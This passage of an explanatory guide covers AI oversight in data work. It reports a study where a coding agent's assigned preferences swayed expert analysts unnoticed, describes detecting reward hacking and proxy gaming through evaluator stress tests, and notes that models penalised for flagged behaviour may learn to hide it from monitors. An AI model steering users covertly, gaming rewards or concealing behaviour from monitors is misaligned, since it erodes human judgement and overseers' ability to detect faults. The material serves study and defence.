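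On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The share choosing a given option was roughly 14% when the agent preferred the alternative and 86% when the agent preferred that option, a difference of 72 percentage points. For the outcome measure, which is the choice of proxy, Zhang and Coston give the figure as 92%.

The agent's preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the agent's randomly assigned preferences on the four earlier analytical decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

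KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, describes how this happened. In 77% of decisions, the agent gave its view before the participant had taken a position. It rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option. In 39% of decisions, the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Participants who had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. Afterwards, 77% of participants repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

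Following the agent was not in itself a mistake, since both options were defensible, and some participants may have found its arguments convincing. Participants knew the methods but not farming, and all worked on one task with artificial data. Nearly a third had at most two years' experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An agent without instructions to take a side might also argue less one-sidedly.

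Even when the researchers assigned the agent no preferences, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If many teams use the same model, their agreement may therefore reflect the model's default preferences rather than independent judgement. Zhang and Coston cite research in which changing either the model or the character it was told to adopt shifted the conclusions that AI analysts drew from the same data, even among analyses that passed an audit.

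None of this is a reason to work without an agent. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes compared with 90. If the two groups were otherwise comparable, the agent prevented many errors but also took over choices that have no right answer.

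A data scientist can write down a preferred option before asking the agent, then ask it for the best case for each alternative. KIberblick also recommends recording which alternatives the agent suggested and which a person checked. Turner suggests putting standing instructions in the file that a coding agent reads when it starts work, telling the agent to point out such choices and explain why a competent analyst might decide differently. The trial didn't test any of these habits, but they address its findings.

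### Where human review helped

Some of the best evidence in favour of reviewers comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff see a risk score before deciding whether to investigate a call. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. A later study of the same hotline by Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the shares of Black and White children whose cases were investigated. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points, but neither study showed that children were safer.

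The hotline staff had information that the model lacked, including what the caller had said. The doctors in the care-management study also had extra information and changed little, but the hotline staff had to reach a decision on every call and knew some of the algorithm's limits from daily use. Zhang and Coston cite interviews with child-welfare workers whose use of algorithmic advice depended on what they knew about a case, pressure from their organisation, and whether the prediction seemed to match the decision they had to make.

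*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. A reviewer who is less accurate than the model will often replace a right answer with a wrong one, so review helps most when the reviewer sees only the types of case that people judge better than the model does.

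Green argues that an agency should have to show that its form of human oversight works before it uses an algorithm, and that the public should be able to examine the evidence. He doesn't argue for removing people. A company can run a small version of this test by slipping 50 recommendations it knows to be wrong into a month's work and counting how many the reviewers catch. It should reverse any they miss before a customer is affected. If the reviewers catch 15, anyone who describes human review as a safeguard should add that it misses about 70% of errors.

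### Warning signs that software can track

People can't read every output, but they can rate a sample, and software can compare their ratings with the proxy. Each month, the support desk could draw 100 replies at random, have engineers rate them without seeing the reward model's scores, and calculate the correlation between the ratings and the scores. A falling correlation suggests that the proxy is becoming a worse measure of the goal.

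Selecting on a noisy proxy can lower its correlation with the goal even while the goal improves, so the team should plot the average human rating as well as the correlation, and stop optimising when the rating levels off.

Small samples make both signals noisy. If the measured correlation is 0.5 across 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.5 to 0.3, the desk would need about 280 ratings from before the fall and another 280 from after it.

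Another approach is to stress-test the proxy. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) compares how a score responds to features that should not matter, such as formatting, with how it responds to content. Suppose a reward model gives a support reply 6.0 points. Adding headings and bullet points raises the score to 7.5, while replacing the correct fix with a wrong one lowers it only to 5.8. The score then depends more on layout than on whether the advice works. Someone also has to check that the reformatted reply still means the same thing, because otherwise the comparison is not valid.

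Akter and colleagues compared their method with expert judgements of 2,156 reinforcement-learning episodes and 1,200 language-model outputs. Precision is the share of the method's flags that were right, and *recall* is the share of gaming cases it flagged.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models | 74.2% | 78.6% |

In the language-model tests, warnings appeared before quality declined. Tracking the correlation between the proxy and true quality worked unchanged in both settings, but the edits had to be designed separately for each.

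Precision will be lower wherever gaming is rarer than in the tests. Suppose half of the language-model outputs in the tests gamed the evaluator. A precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% would then mean the method wrongly flags about 27% of legitimate outputs. If only 50 of every 1,000 outputs in daily use game the evaluator, then at the same rates the method would flag about 39 of them along with 260 legitimate ones, so only 13% of its warnings would be correct. The warnings would still help people decide which outputs to read first.

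Akter and colleagues also used the warnings to correct training, which reduced reward hacking by 54.6% in reinforcement learning and raised the language models' win rate with human judges by 8.3 points. But penalising a model for what a monitor flags can teach it to hide the behaviour instead of stopping it. A team that uses one set of warnings in training should therefore keep a separate check that it doesn't use in training.

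### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Such systems include software that ranks job applicants, marks exams or assesses credit. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias
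- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that organisations using such a system must assign people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support to oversee it. These duties were due to apply from August 2026. Under amendments that EU lawmakers agreed in 2026, they apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate.

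Green's criticism applies to part of this list. Warning people about automation bias may do little to reduce it, and in the farming study neither experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected people from the agent's influence. The authority to override a decision is also of little use without enough time to examine it. Someone who checks 300 decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each.

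The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made that harder by ruling that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

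The support desk's system would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee it. Many harmful proxies are in products like this, where staff have to arrange any oversight themselves.

### What a data scientist can do without authority over the product

A data scientist often can't choose the goal or block a launch, but can still influence what happens when the proxy fails.

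A data scientist can write down the assumptions behind a metric on one page. For the support desk, the page would record that the label counts abandoned tickets as successes, that engineers sent the closing warning mostly to customers whose problem had gone away, and that nobody has measured courtesy. It should also include who chose the target and what evidence would show that the choice was wrong. The head of support can then correct a false assumption before training, and there is a record that they were told about it.

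A stopping rule is easier to agree on before the results come in. Once the board has seen a 90% closure rate, any threshold that would end the project will seem too strict. A useful rule specifies a measure, a limit, an action and the person who takes it. For example, the desk phones 200 customers with closed tickets each month, and if 20 or more say their problem is unsolved, the operations manager switches off the closing warning within a day.

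The team can check such a rule in advance. In the earlier example, system B wrongly closed 50 of its 860 tickets, and system E wrongly closed 120 of its 900. The rule would have a more than 90% chance of stopping E in its first month. It would stop B in about 1.3% of months, which gives about a 15% chance of at least one false alarm a year. The head of support can decide whether that is acceptable before anyone knows which system the rule will affect.

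**Raising specific concerns.** OpenAI's testers said that the model felt slightly off, which gave the people deciding on the launch little to act on. A worried data scientist should attach examples, estimate how common the problem is, and propose a test that could prove the worry wrong. "Eleven of the 50 highest-scoring conversations ended with the customer giving up; please delay the launch by three days so that we can phone 200 people" is much harder to dismiss. The message should go to a named person who can stop the launch, with a deadline for answering. It helps to agree beforehand that the old system stays in place if no answer comes.

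**A data scientist can refuse when the other steps fail.** The refusal can be narrow, such as declining to describe the closure rate as a measure of solved problems, to sign off a validation report, or to build the part that sends the closing warning. It can also cover a whole project, as with the coeliac model. Somebody else may build the system anyway, and people can lose their jobs for refusing, so refusal works better when several colleagues do it together. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics tells members to report signs of risk that might lead to harm, and says whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing. It also warns that careless reports can do harm themselves, which is another reason to have the assumptions, the agreed limit and the examples in writing.
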